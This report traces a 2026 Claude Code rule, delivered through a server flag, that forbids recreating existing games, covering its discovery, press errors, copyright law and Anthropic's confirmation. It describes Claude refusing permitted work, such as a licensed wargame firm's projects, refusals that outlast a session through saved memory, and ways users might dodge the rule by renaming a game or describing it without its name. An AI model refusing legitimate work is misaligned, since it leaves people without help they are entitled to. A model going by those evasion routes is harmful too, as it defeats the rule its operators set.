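The date is Chasm's estimate, and the post did not explain its basis. Chasm could not have worked it out from the configuration file alone, because the file holds only what the latest refresh brought. An older copy, perhaps from a backup, could have narrowed the date to a range of days, between the last copy without the rule and the first copy with it. That would fit the word "around". But Chasm may equally have relied on other users' accounts, or on when Claude began to behave differently.

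The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients, opened a GitHub issue on 30 October that also dated the instruction to around 27 October, but probably took the date from Chasm's post, which was already spreading. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports an update in which the developer said that Claude had kept doing the work after that date and began refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects. The developer therefore can't have worked out the date from the first refusal.

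Some later coverage dropped the "around". On 2 November Morri wrote that the change had reached Claude Code on 27 October, but still credited Chasm for the claim that users could not turn it off. 3DM kept "around" and "reportedly". If the estimate is roughly right, the rule was in use for about three days before anyone published it. Constantin found no mention of the rule in Claude Code's changelog.

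### The first reports

The earliest press report appears to be Parreno's, which the gaming site Gameranx published at 10:54 UTC on 30 October, just under four hours after the post. Parreno reproduced Chasm's text in full and linked the flag's name to the Hacker News thread from May, so readers could see that the channel was not new. The headline described a crackdown on "ports and decompilations", but the rule as posted mentions neither. Parreno also compared the rule with Roblox's recent ban on vibe-coded ports of Halo and Left 4 Dead, and expected other AI companies to follow Anthropic.

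By that evening the post had passed 1.2 million views, according to *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones*, published the same day. The article names two other sites that had covered the story by then, the Russian technology site Habr and the cryptocurrency news site Crypto Briefing. Neither site had a statement from Anthropic.

PlayGround.ru's *Claude Code ограничил воссоздание существующих игр*, also published on the first day, treated the instruction as a new detail in an ongoing story. The Russian gaming site had already reported that Anthropic was tightening Claude's limits on copying software and games, under a headline that said people who decompile and recompile games were worried.

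Tom's Hardware reporter Bruno Ferreira found the story through a wave of complaints about refusals on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker. Some came from developers who said Claude had blocked reverse engineering unrelated to copying a game.

Sources differ by a day on the date of Ferreira's first report. Tom's Hardware dates it to Friday 30 October, and Constantin to Saturday. It was out by Saturday, because Park (2026), in *Claude Now Blocks Game Cloning, and Some Legit Work Too*, cited it that day. Friday is more likely, because a publisher's own date is better evidence than another site's recollection, and an article published on a Friday evening in New York would already be dated Saturday in Europe.

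For about a day, some reports quoted the rule but described hardly any refusals, while others described refusals without quoting the rule. Park relied on Tom's Hardware and Mashable, and wrote that the sources did not give the specific wording of the new restrictions, although Parreno had published it a day earlier. Park compared the restrictions to an overly aggressive spam filter that also catches legitimate mail. Park's example was a question about why a game crashes on startup, which the rule's two sentences do not forbid answering.

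The cyber safeguards may explain some of the complaints that the game rule does not. In the same month, they flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. Tom's Hardware acknowledged that the timing of the two kinds of restriction could be a coincidence, as Constantin noted. But the full headline of its article *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* also mentions users' reports about reverse engineering, so someone who read only the headline could easily mistake the two kinds of restriction for one policy.

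### Reports that the rule was "in the code"

The story reached the Turkish technology press on 31 October, when DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Claude'un mevcut oyunları yeniden oluşturmasını yasakladı* reported that Anthropic had banned Claude from recreating existing video games, even with their names changed. According to the article's summary, the new rule had emerged "in Claude Code's code".

The same day, another Turkish site, ShiftDelete.Net, published a fuller version in very similar words. Öztürk (2026) wrote in *Claude oyun yasağı* that the rule was in the code of version 2.1.314. Anthropic could reportedly switch it on for Opus 5.5 alone or for every model in the program. Öztürk concluded that the rule's scope was still unclear and that Anthropic had not explained it.

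Chasm's screenshot showed a saved server setting, so "in the code" is a misleading description of it. Someone searching the program itself would have found the flag's name but not the two sentences. The phrase also implies that everyone with a given version had the rule, but text sent through a flag may not reach all of them.

Öztürk's details may come from a different discovery, though, since Chasm's post named no version and no model. If Anthropic had moved the rule into the program by version 2.1.314, somebody could have examined that version and found the two sentences there, with a separate switch for Opus 5.5. Öztürk did not name anyone who had done this or quote the code. Version 2.1.314 may also have been the one somebody was running when they saw the rule, which then led to the phrase "in the code". This second explanation is simpler, but it does not account for the detail about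 models.

Turkish readers had a more up-to-date account by the end of the day. *Claude Code, oyun kopyalamayı sınırlıyor* (Küstür, 2026), on the site Teknoblog, included Anthropic's confirmation, by way of the trade publication Game Developer.

### What the screenshot could prove

Before Osmani confirmed the rule, the only evidence for its exact wording was one user's screenshot. It shows a plain text file that its owner can edit, so a forger could have added two sentences and taken the screenshot within a minute. *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* therefore began its conclusion with "If the screenshot is accurate".

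There were good reasons to think the rule was genuine, since Anthropic had acknowledged the channel in May and developers had traced an unwelcome instruction to it in July. All of this was public, so a forger could have known it too, but Chasm was claiming only a new use of a known channel.

Even a genuine screenshot would have shown only that Anthropic's servers had sent those words to at least one machine. It would not have shown how many other users had the rule, whether Anthropic meant it as a short trial, which models it applied to, or whether Claude obeyed it. To find out whether Claude obeyed, somebody had to ask it for a copy of a game.

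Öztürk describes tests of this kind without naming the tester. Claude refused to recreate Pokémon Diamond, citing the new rules. But it agreed to build the game from the user's own files, and to help convert the game's disassembled code into readable C (a programming language), make development tools for it, and recompile it for Windows.

This pattern fits the text that Chasm posted, which forbids recreation and does not mention decompilation. The citation also matters, since a model that refused to copy a Nintendo game only because of its training would have no new rule to cite. However, the tests cover only what Claude agreed to do, and Öztürk does not report whether Claude completed any of that work.

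Test results may also have depended on whether the tester had mentioned the rule to Claude first. At Conflict Simulations, Claude did the work until the developer asked about the rule, then refused, even in new sessions on the same code. A commenter on the GitHub issue suggested that the project's saved memory or its Git history (the record of past changes to the code) was causing the later refusals. If so, a user who pasted in Chasm's post and asked whether it applied could have caused refusals on a machine that had never received the rule, and those refusals would have seemed to confirm the post.

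In July, some users had tried asking Claude to quote its own instructions. That method carries a similar risk once a text is famous, because a model that has just read the two sentences in the conversation can repeat them whether or not they are in its system prompt.

A better test would have given the same request, without mentioning any rule, to two fresh sessions with the same model, one with the flag's text and one without. None of these early reports describes such a test.

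### The installation without the rule

One outlet checked one of its own machines. *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* reports that on 30 October that machine's copy of Claude Code, version 2.1.310, had no value for tengu_heron_brook among its saved server settings. The article concluded that the rule had not reached every user.

That is the most likely explanation, since Anthropic can send a flag's text to only some users. But several other causes would have produced the same empty result.

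The model is one of them. Osmani's confirmation tied the rule to Claude Opus 5.5, and the article does not specify which model the checked installation used. A difference in model would explain the result only if the server fills the flag according to the model. If the server sends everyone the same text and Claude Code decides later whether it applies, the rule would have been on the disk whatever the model.

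The installation might also not have been fetching flags at the time. Turning off usage reporting stops the fetching, and people who run a website about VPNs and online privacy are perhaps more likely than most to have turned it off. The article refers to other server settings saved on the machine, so the installation had probably fetched flags at some point, but those settings could have been old. The machine could also have been in its first session after an upgrade, when new values may not have arrived yet.

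Finally, Öztürk's version number raises the possibility that Anthropic was moving the two sentences from the flag into the program. If so, it could have already emptied the flag for some users, and a refresh would then have deleted their saved text. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, a user with no saved value could still be working under the rule, and the article's check would have missed such users because it looked only at saved settings.

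The result therefore did little to undermine Chasm. One machine had the rule and the other didn't, which is what a partial rollout would look like. A few dozen similar checks, with the version and model noted for each, could have distinguished between these explanations within an afternoon.

### Whether users could turn it off

Chasm's claim that no setting could turn the rule off was too broad. *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* points out that the claim contradicts the opt-out the Anthropic employee had described in May. The opt-out should work on a ban as well as on a test, since Claude Code cannot add text it never receives.

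Chasm was right in a narrower sense, because no setting turned off only the game rule. To remove its two sentences, a user had to opt out of every prompt experiment.

It is also unclear how well the opt-out worked for people who already had the rule, because it left the saved copy on their disks. If Claude Code still read that copy, the model could have kept receiving the old text, and Chasm's claim would have been true in practice for those users. Even if Claude Code ignored the copy, a user who opted out and then opened the file might have seen the rule and concluded that the settings did nothing.

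No report from those two days describes anyone opting out and then asking Claude for a copy of a game. The effect of opting out could also have changed between versions. If version 2.1.314 itself contained the two sentences, as Öztürk's account may mean, refusing text from the server would not have removed them.

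## What the rule says and which requests it covers

The game rule, as Chasm posted it and Parreno reprinted it, is 34 words long. The first sentence tells Claude to build original games, games that belong to a genre, and games made from "the user's own designs and assets". The second tells it not to build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even one that "is renamed or called original".

The rule contains no definitions, examples or reasons. Osmani gave a reason in a post on X, but the post was not part of the rule, so Claude had to infer from the wording what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

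### The wording, clause by clause

Few games are completely original. Willison's Tree Appreciator, for example, is a new game based on spot-the-difference, a very old game.

The permission for genre games matters more. Platform games have shared running, jumping and pits for decades, and without this permission a cautious model might treat each new one as a copy of an earlier one. A genre is harder to identify when a single game has only just started it. After the wave of haystack clones on Steam, games about searching hay for a needle could be seen as either a very small genre or many copies of one specific game.

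The last permission covers games made from a user's own designs (the rules, levels and characters) and assets (the pictures, models and sounds). The "and" might mean that a user needs both. But many small developers design their own games and buy the art online, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant to exclude them. The permission for original games would usually cover their work anyway.

The rule limits what Claude may "build", so Claude can still explain how Tetris awards points. But people rarely build a whole game with one request. Someone might ask for falling pieces on Monday, for full rows to disappear on Tuesday, and for a preview of the next piece on Wednesday. None of these features is a recreation on its own, but Claude can read the project's files, so by Wednesday it may recognize that together they recreate Tetris. It would then have to stop halfway through the project.

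A "specific existing game" does not have to be on sale. It can be a prototype that a developer has shown only in a video. But Claude can apply the rule only to games it recognizes, from its training or from something in the session. It can easily recognize Tetris, but the haystack game first drew attention only a month before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, probably too late for the model to have learned about it. New games are also arriving faster. Kicevski (2026), in *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*, reports that the latest Steam Next Fest had twice as many demos as the one before, with AI-assisted games making up most of the increase. The rule therefore protects Nintendo better than it protects the small studios that were cancelling their demos.

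Without the final clause, users could easily have used the first sentence to get around the second. A user who wanted Tetris could ask for an original game called Block Tower, in which shapes made of four squares fall into a well, and Claude might have accepted the word "original" without checking. With the clause, Claude can't rely on a new title or the user's description. It has to compare the game with others it knows and decide for itself whether the game is too similar to any of them.

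This disadvantages honest users, because a developer who independently came up with something close to an older game cannot settle the matter by saying so. The clause mentions only a new name and the word "original", not a claim to own the game, but a model instructed to look past what users call their games may also discount the claim "I made this".

### What the text leaves undefined

The rule does not define how closely a game must match the original to count as a "recreation". The word could cover only games with the same levels, characters and art, or any game with the same rules. If a user asked for a game with every rule of Tetris but with fruit in place of the blocks, Claude could build it under the narrow meaning but would have to refuse under the broad one.

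The second sentence does not mention owners either. Osmani's post, which Leong reproduces, described the aim as steering Claude away from "someone else's specific game", but the words "someone else's" do not appear in the rule as posted. They would have made it clear that the rule does not cover people working on their own released games, though not whether it covers people working under a licence.

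The rule makes no exception for private use. A student who writes Pong as a first programming exercise is recreating a specific existing game, just like a company that plans to sell a copy on Steam.

### Seven requests

The readings below are based only on the posted wording, applied to seven invented requests. Claude was not tested on these requests and may have answered some of them differently.

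Suppose a user asks for a falling-block puzzle game. The rule allows the request because it names a genre, but the result could still break the rule. The genre grew out of Tetris, and the most obvious version of it is Tetris itself, with seven pieces of four squares each falling into a field ten squares wide. To stay within the rule, Claude might have to choose other shapes without being asked.

If the user asks for Tetris under a new name, the rule forbids it. This is the clearest of the seven cases, and the final clause fits it best.

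A user can also describe a famous game without naming it, for example one in which a yellow disc eats dots in a maze while four coloured ghosts chase it. Claude would almost certainly recognize this as Pac-Man, and the rule does not depend on names. "A maze game with dots and enemies", however, describes a genre. The rule's text gives no guidance on how specific a description must be to count as a request for a recreation.

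Read literally, the rule forbids building chess, backgammon, or noughts and crosses, because each is a specific existing game and a program that follows its rules recreates it. Nobody owns these games, so a model that had inferred the rule's purpose would build them. Public-domain video games are much rarer, because US copyright in a company's work generally lasts 95 years and no video game is that old. Some owners have given up their rights early, but the rule makes no exception for their games.

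A developer who released a phone game in 2019 might want a version that runs in a browser. The two sentences conflict here, because the designs and assets are the user's own but the port would recreate an existing game. The text gives neither sentence priority. The better reading is that the permission takes priority, since otherwise developers would lose it on the day they released their games. Claude would also have to believe that the user is the developer. Original source code with years of recorded changes would be good evidence of that, unlike a folder of decompiled code.

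A studio with a contract to remake another company's game is worse off, because none of the three permissions clearly applies. The designs and assets belong to the other company, and a faithful remake is neither original nor just another game in the genre. The second sentence forbids exactly this kind of work, even though the studio has the owner's permission and is not breaking the usage policy. Some firms do little except port and remake other companies' games. This request is where the rule's wording departs furthest from the aim Osmani described.

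The last case is a user who wants to add a level to a game they have bought. The rule probably does not apply, because the new level does not recreate the game and players still need the game to use it. Other mods rebuild an older game's whole map and story inside a newer one, and these are recreations in the ordinary sense, even if their makers call them something else.

### Copyright law on game clones

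US copyright law can protect the expression of an idea, meaning the particular form an author gives it, but not the idea itself. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The U.S. Copyright Office's public leaflet *Games* (2016) applies this to games. Copyright does not cover the idea for a game, its title or the way people play it, but it can cover the artwork, text and music. Once a game is public, others may make another game "based on similar principles".

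Courts also leave some expression unprotected. The merger doctrine excludes expression from copyright when there are few or no other ways to express the idea, and the related doctrine of scènes à faire excludes the stock elements of a subject. A realistic golf game needs clubs, sand traps and something to show the wind, so the first company to make such a game cannot stop others from including them.

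Two rulings from 2012 show how judges apply these principles to clones. The first concerned Mino, an iPhone game that Xio Interactive released in May 2009. According to the judge's opinion in *Tetris Holding, LLC et al v. Xio Interactive* (Wolfson, 2012), Xio admitted copying Tetris. It had downloaded the official iPhone version to work from and had asked for a licence, which Tetris Holding refused. Before the release, Xio also studied the law, found that nobody held a patent on the rules of Tetris, and concluded that it could take anything connected with the rules or how the game worked. Apple removed Mino from its store that August after Tetris Holding sent DMCA notices. Xio contested the notices, and Tetris Holding sued in December.

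Wolfson began with the abstract idea of Tetris, which anyone may use. The player turns falling shapes made of squares to fill rows, full rows disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. But Wolfson considered the look of the seven pieces, the way they move, and a field of exactly 20 by 10 squares to be expression. Xio replied that these were part of the rules. Wolfson rejected this because anyone could turn almost any feature of a game into a rule by describing it in enough detail, and copyright would then protect nothing. Xio's own expert had conceded that a designer could make the pieces in "an almost unlimited number of ways".

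Wolfson's opinion gives Dr. Mario, a Nintendo game from the early 1990s, as an example of what Xio could have done. According to her, it used the rules of Tetris but expressed them in a new way, with coloured pills and viruses in place of bricks. Xio made no such effort with Mino. Wolfson put screenshots of Mino and Tetris side by side and found that an ordinary user could not have told them apart. Some of the smaller features that Xio copied, such as the preview of the next piece, might not have infringed by themselves, but Wolfson was troubled by the wholesale copying of the look.

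On 30 May 2012 Wolfson ruled for Tetris Holding without a trial, on both copyright and trade dress, the distinctive appearance by which buyers recognize a product. IPWatchdog's *Tetris Gets Permanent Injunction Against Xio* (2013) reported the final court order the following February.

The second case, Spry Fox v. LolApps, was harder because the copy had new art. In Spry Fox's Triple Town, the player places objects on a six-by-six grid, and three matching objects merge into a better one, so three bushes become a tree. 6Waves LolApps was going to make the iPhone version. Patent Arcade's *Bears Versus Yetis the Triple Town Copyright Infringement Case* reports that 6Waves pulled out in December 2011 and announced its own game, Yeti Town, around the same time. Yeti Town played almost identically but replaced the meadows with snow and the bears with yetis. Spry Fox's founder said 6Waves had access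 to the source code during the talks, according to MCV's *Judge rules Spry Fox has plausibly identified enough copying*.

Spry Fox sued, and in September 2012 the judge refused 6Waves's request to dismiss the claim. Law professor Goldman points out in *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons* that the judge first excluded much of what Spry Fox was relying on, because the grid size and in-game shop prices were functional and points and coins were standard in games. Goldman thought this seemed to point to an easy win for 6Waves. But the judge found the remaining similarities in setting and theme close enough for the case to continue, since a snowfield is "not so different from a meadow". In a passage that Schwimmer Legal (2012) quotes, the judge compared a video game to a screenplay, with its own plot, mood and characters. The judge also thought the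 title Yeti Town could be evidence that 6Waves was copying Triple Town, and Goldman was incredulous at this.

The companies settled that October, and Spry Fox took ownership of Yeti Town. The judge had decided only that Spry Fox had a plausible claim, and no court ruled on whether Yeti Town infringed. An article in Game Developer overstates the ruling when it says the court shut down 6Waves's attempt to profit from Triple Town. The article also warns that too much protection could let one developer own an entire genre for decades.

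### Where the rule and the law differ

GamesIndustry.biz's *Triple Town-Yeti Town lawsuit can proceed* quotes the judge as writing that the question was "not whether the games are similar (they certainly are)" but whether the similarity infringed Spry Fox's rights. The game rule depends only on whether the games are similar. The table applies both tests to the seven requests.

| Request | The rule as posted | US copyright law |
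|---|---|---|
| Falling-block puzzle game | Allowed | Lawful if it looks different from existing games |
| Tetris under a new name | Forbidden | Infringes if it keeps the look of Tetris |
| Famous game, described but not named | Forbidden if Claude recognizes it | Depends on how much expression it copies |
| Chess | Forbidden if read literally | Lawful |
| Port of the user's own released game | Unclear, because the two sentences conflict | Lawful if the user still holds the rights |
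| Licensed remake | Forbidden | Lawful within the terms of the licence |
| Mod | Probably outside the rule | The owner can object, though many allow mods |

The rule is stricter than the law when the copier has permission or doesn't need it. It may also be stricter about games with new art. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that a clone maker's liability often depends on whether it created a new visual design. Someone who asks for a game with the rules of Tetris but entirely new pieces, colours and theme could be as safe in court as Nintendo was with Dr. Mario, yet Claude could still class the game as a recreation. The rule also has no equivalent of fair use, which excuses some copying under copyright law depending on such things as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

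The two agree fairly well on new names. A different title does not excuse infringement, and Xio's sincere belief that it had copied only unprotected parts was not a defence.

The rule is less strict than copyright law about copying parts of a game. Wolfson describes a 1982 appeals court decision on a Pac-Man imitation. The court gave the maze and dots very little protection but found that copying the characters was enough to infringe. A new racing game starring Mario could therefore infringe Nintendo's copyright without recreating any specific game. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a US judge has also allowed Riot Games, the company behind League of Legends, to proceed with a lawsuit that involves characters and artwork.

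Fallout: New York, one of the best-known projects of the autumn, falls into this gap. It borrowed from the Fallout series as a whole but does not seem to have copied any single game in it, so a literal reading of the rule would have allowed Claude to build it.

Permission to build "games in a genre" also doesn't make every such game lawful. A patent can cover how a game plays, and Nintendo obtained one for Dr. Mario. A user's "own designs" may belong to a former employer or a publisher, so building a game from them could be unlawful even though the rule allows it.

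### A short rule and its main weakness

There are good reasons to keep such a rule short and broad. Courts have not managed to write a precise one. Wolfson quotes a judge's 1960 remark that decisions about where an idea ends and its expression begins "must therefore inevitably be ad hoc", and Goldman doubted that clear guidance on clones would ever come. If judges with weeks to compare two games cannot state the boundary in advance, Anthropic is unlikely to manage it in a system prompt. Anthropic is also free to turn down some lawful work to stay well away from that boundary.

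A detailed rule would also be easier to get around. If it exempted licensed work, users who wanted a copy would say they had a licence. If it listed the protected parts of a game, users could do what Xio did and take everything else. In July, Anthropic argued for trimming system prompts because newer models "have better judgement". That argument also favours a short rule, though less strongly here than for code comments.

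The main objection is that the rule cannot separate piracy from permitted work, because the difference often lies outside the game. Two studios could send Claude the same request and the same files when only one has a contract, and no wording would let Claude know for certain which one. But Anthropic could have written the rule to handle that uncertainty, for example by having Claude ask who owns the game and accept the answer unless something in the project contradicted it. Some people would lie, and Claude would build some copies that it should not, but publishers could still have those taken down, as they had been doing all month. A developer whose licensed project stalls has no similar remedy, so the objection seems stronger than the case for the rule as Anthropic wrote it.

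Anthropic has promoted a project that Claude should have declined under the second sentence of the rule. At its San Francisco developer conference, Anthropic (2026) presented a session on how one person and Claude had "resurrected" an online role-playing game from 1999. Claude explored the original, built its own tools and then ported the game to modern software. The session's description does not mention who owned the game.

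## Anthropic's confirmation, 30 October to 2 November 2026

Addy Osmani confirmed the rule on X at about 16:59 UTC (9:59 a.m. in California) on 30 October, just under ten hours after Chasm's post. Tom's Hardware describes Osmani's post as a reply. Both times come from the numbers in the posts' web addresses.

GamesRadar+ identifies Osmani as a member of technical staff, a title AI companies use for engineers and researchers at many levels. Osmani's work includes explaining Claude to programmers. On the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Osmani (2026) advised users in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* to hand over a whole task in one message and describe what a finished result looks like. The guide also told them to delete any line asking the model to think carefully, because it already thinks before every reply. Osmani is well placed to know what Claude Code's prompt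 contains, having written Anthropic's own advice on prompting Opus 5.5.

### What Osmani wrote

The post, which Leong reproduces in full, is 75 words long. Osmani wrote that when Claude Code ran on Opus 5.5, its prompt now included two extra sentences, meant to "steer" the model away from copying "someone else's specific game". The reason Osmani gave was that the usage policy forbids customers to infringe intellectual property with Claude's help. Original games, genre games and games built from users' own designs and assets "are meant to keep working". Osmani said Anthropic would keep adjusting the rule to strike the right balance, and invited people to send in anything of their own that Claude had turned down.

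Osmani's wording was cautious. "Steer" means influence, and Kicevski rightly read the two sentences as guidance that could not guarantee Claude would refuse every request for a copy. "Meant to keep working" states an intention, so Claude might still refuse some original games by mistake. Morri, writing in Spanish, left out that caution and told readers that such games keep working just as before.

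Osmani offered to look at refusals involving "something that's yours". A studio with a contract to remake another company's game breaks no policy, but it doesn't own the game. Osmani may have been willing to look at such cases too, but the post doesn't mention them or explain how a developer should prove ownership.

In *Anthropic is finally drawing a line around game clones*, the blogger claudenews (2026) thought the offer showed that Anthropic knew the rule would need human judgement, and doubted that the rule would achieve much if people could get an obvious copy by leaving out the original's name. The point about human judgement seems right, although one employee's inbox is a poor substitute for an appeals process. It works better as a way to collect examples of wrong refusals, which Anthropic could use to rewrite the rule's wording for everyone.

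Anthropic may also have been able to exempt individual developers. In the early-2026 code, its servers worked out each flag's value separately for each user, so they could have sent one developer an empty text. This would have worked only if the rule arrived through the flag. Osmani did not promise any such exemptions.

### Chasm's post and Osmani's compared

Osmani's post supports some of what Chasm had published and leaves the rest where it was.

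| Point | Chasm's post | Osmani's post |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Claude Code |
| Model | No mention | Opus 5.5 |
| Text of the rule | Two sentences, quoted in full | Two sentences, described |
| Renamed copies | Forbidden | No mention |
| How the rule arrives | From Anthropic's servers, under tengu_heron_brook | No mention |
| Start date | Around 27 October | No mention |
| Reason | None given | Infringement breaks the usage policy |
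| Turning it off | No setting for it | No mention |
| Number of users affected | No mention | No mention |
| Later changes | No mention | More adjustments to come |

The two posts agree closely where they overlap. Chasm's text has two sentences, the same number Osmani gave, and Osmani listed the same three kinds of permitted game in the same order. If Osmani was replying to Chasm, some of this wording may come from Chasm's post. But an Anthropic employee who saw a false version spreading would have had good reason to correct it, and Osmani used its terms. The text is therefore very probably genuine, or close to it, although Osmani never quoted the rule or said that Chasm's version was correct.

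The clause about renamed copies has weaker support because nothing in Osmani's post corresponds to it. It is probably genuine too, since it belongs to a sentence that Osmani otherwise described accurately, but the evidence for it is still Chasm's screenshot. Kicevski opened by stating as fact that Anthropic had given the model this clause, before mentioning Osmani.

Osmani's phrase "someone else's" doesn't appear in Chasm's text, so Chasm's copy may have been incomplete. More likely, Osmani was explaining the rule's aim in ordinary language and didn't notice, or didn't mind, that the phrase made the rule sound narrower than it was.

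Osmani did not mention the flag. "Added to the prompt" could describe text sent from a server or text shipped inside the program, so the post does not settle whether version 2.1.314 contained the rule, as Öztürk had reported. The post is consistent with Öztürk's statement that Anthropic could switch the rule on for Opus 5.5 alone.

The start date also remains Chasm's estimate. Osmani's post establishes only that the rule was in place by the morning of 30 October.

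Read plainly, "Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5" covers everyone who used that model in the program. But Osmani could have left out a gradual release for brevity, and at least one installation had no text saved under the flag that day. The post also doesn't mention Anthropic's other products, so it doesn't indicate whether the Claude chat apps had a similar instruction.

The usage policy explains why Anthropic objects to infringement, but not why the company acted in the last week of October, why it singled out games, or whether a publisher had complained. The choice of Opus 5.5 is easier to understand, because that model had set off the autumn's surge of unofficial ports. Blake called the rule a direct response to pressure from developers, who had been asking Valve how it would prevent AI-made clones from flooding Steam. That is plausible, but Osmani mentioned no such pressure.

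Osmani did not describe the rule as a test. The promise of further adjustments is consistent with either a trial or a permanent rule, but the stated reason suggests a permanent one, since Anthropic would still object to infringement after a trial ended.

### An employee's post, not a company announcement

On 1 November, nearly 45 hours after Osmani's post, Constantin wrote for The Next Web that Anthropic had not announced a change. This was literally defensible, since Osmani had posted from an account in his own name and Constantin had found nothing about the rule in Claude Code's changelog. But a reader would have wrongly concluded that nobody at Anthropic had explained the refusals.

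Constantin cited the first Tom's Hardware report to show that there was no official statement. In a second article, on 2 November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Osmani's reply came "hot on the heels" of the first report, which it dated to Friday 30 October. The reply could have followed the report only if the report came out before about 1 p.m. New York time. If it came out later that day, Osmani's post was already public when Tom's Hardware found no statement.

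Zouhoum (2026) made the opposite mistake in *Anthropic schränkt Claude Code für Spiele-Klone ein*, on the German site EndeNews, by writing that the change had been "officially" reported on 30 October. Osmani wrote "we" and described a company decision, so his post is good evidence of what Anthropic did. But it is still a short social media message, and Anthropic could revise its position without withdrawing any published document.

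Anthropic did not publish the rule in either of the two obvious places. Its changelog had an entry about the safeguards that day but none about the game rule, and its public page of system prompts leaves out Claude Code's. Without an official copy, nobody outside the company could check Chasm's text word for word. The reports of 2 November relied on Osmani's post.

In May, too, an Anthropic employee had explained the remote channel only after a user found it. Both explanations were prompt and fairly candid, but most customers were unlikely to see either.

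### How the confirmation reached the press

The Polish magazine PC Format was among the first to report Osmani's explanation. Its article *Anthropic ogranicza klonowanie gier przez AI* (2026) appeared at 09:35 UTC on 31 October, less than 17 hours after the post, and gave both the model and the intellectual-property reason. The trade publication Game Developer had also reported the confirmation by 31 October, when Küstür cited it.

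On the evening of 1 November, more than two days after Osmani's post, Takahashi (2026) relayed Game Developer's story on the trade site GamesBeat under the headline *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*. Takahashi wrote that Anthropic was "reportedly" acting against remakes of popular or upcoming games. The headline's "may be" was out of date, and "upcoming" was an addition, since neither Chasm's text nor Osmani's post mentions unreleased games.

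Osmani answered on 30 October, the day the rule became public, but most of the English-language coverage followed on Monday 2 November, when Tom's Hardware, GamesRadar+, Leong and Kicevski all quoted him. The weekend probably accounts for much of the delay. Readers who date the confirmation from these articles will put it three days late and may wrongly think that Anthropic let complaints build up before answering.

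The headlines also varied in how much they attributed to Anthropic. The Verge's, which claudenews links to, was "Anthropic clamps down on Claude's AI video game clones". Game Developer's was "Anthropic ordered Claude to stop remaking video games". "Clones" suggests copying somebody else's work, which is closer to the aim Osmani described. "Remaking" is closer to the rule as Chasm posted it, which would also apply to a studio remaking its own game. "Ordered" is stronger than Osmani's "steer", although "Don't build" is phrased as an order.

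Both headlines come from coverage relayed by the entertainment site Explosion and claudenews. Explosion also included Engadget's version, in which the update stops Claude from remaking "current titles". Mercer (2026), in *Anthropic Adds Two Sentences to Claude Code to Block Game Clones*, compared several outlets' headlines and said that the sources gave neither the exact wording nor the cause of the change. Parreno had printed the wording three days earlier, and GamesRadar+ published it with Osmani's reason on the same day as Explosion's article. "Current titles" could also mislead, since the rule covers existing games of any age.

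### Reports that went beyond the evidence

The most serious error is in a list of key points, where Blake wrote that Osmani had confirmed that the restriction had already blocked legitimate work, "including security research". Osmani's post does not mention security or reverse engineering, and it refers to wrong refusals only as something that might happen. Blake also contradicts this claim later in the article, writing that Anthropic had not confirmed any link between the game rule and users' complaints about blocked reverse engineering.

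The rule's wording and the complaints from users show that it was already imprecise. Blake also treated the promise to keep adjusting the rule as proof of this, but a company can promise adjustments before it knows of any mistakes.

The article also has smaller errors. It dates the discovery to 27 October and the confirmation to three days later, but 27 October is Chasm's estimate of when the rule arrived. It also changes "Don't build" to "Do not build" inside quotation marks. The meaning is the same, but readers who compared the two versions might have thought Anthropic had issued a second text.

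Leong wrote that the instruction also covers users who try to disguise a copy by "altering metadata" (the descriptive information attached to a file), but the text Chasm posted mentions only renaming a game or calling it original. A picture caption in Leong's article describes the change as filters "within Opus 5.5", although Osmani's post, quoted just below it, places the two sentences in Claude Code's prompt. A filter inside the model would also have affected Anthropic's other products.

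GamesRadar+ reported that Osmani's post revealed the rule, but Chasm had already revealed it that morning. GamesRadar+ also expected the rule to stop AI-made PC ports and recompilations, at least in theory. Its main example was a PC port of Bloodborne, with multiplayer and mouse support, that went viral in October. The port's credits showed that Claude had contributed to almost every part. Such a port might count as a recreation, but neither Chasm's text nor Osmani's post mentions ports or recompilation. In Öztürk's account, Claude agreed to help recompile a game that it had refused to recreate.

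Press coverage continued to overstate the rule after Anthropic revised it. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the spread of cloning and reverse engineering had forced Anthropic "to completely block its AI tools" from doing either. The rule that Osmani confirmed applied to one model in one program and did not mention reverse engineering. Readers who thought the first version was a complete block would also have overestimated how much Anthropic gave up when it loosened the rule.

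## Developers' complaints and the revised rule, November 2026

On 30 October, the day Osmani invited people to send in wrong refusals, the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC reported one on GitHub as issue 106167. The company makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The report is the best-documented complaint about the game rule, mainly because Constantin read the thread and described how the refusals began.

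Claude continued the work for a time after the estimated date the rule was added. It began to refuse only when the owner asked whether the rule affected the company's projects. It cited an instruction against reproducing games and refused again when the owner opened new sessions on the same code.

The rule may have been in the prompt all along without Claude connecting it to the job. Most requests in a half-finished project are small, such as correcting how units cross a river, and don't look like copying a game. The owner's question would have made Claude compare the whole project with the printed game, and a faithful digital version of a published wargame is a recreation in the ordinary sense of the word. Alternatively, Anthropic's servers may not have sent the rule to this machine, and Claude may have learned of it from the question.

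If the first explanation is right, the owner lost Claude's help by asking whether the copying was allowed. People with no right to make a copy are less likely to ask.

### How a refusal could outlast its session

A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so Claude should not have remembered its decision. A commenter on the issue suggested that the project's saved memory or its Git history had carried the refusal into the new session. Both are possible, but Anthropic has not confirmed the explanation.

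Saved memory is the more direct route. Suppose Claude decides that a project breaks the rule and saves a note: "This project recreates a published wargame, so do not continue." The next day, Claude Code loads the note before the owner types anything. Claude then treats its earlier judgement as settled fact and has little reason to reconsider it.

The Git history could do the same through the short messages that describe each change to the code. If a message included the explanation that work had stopped because of the rule, any session that read the history would see it. A later session might also find a file that Claude had written while checking the projects.

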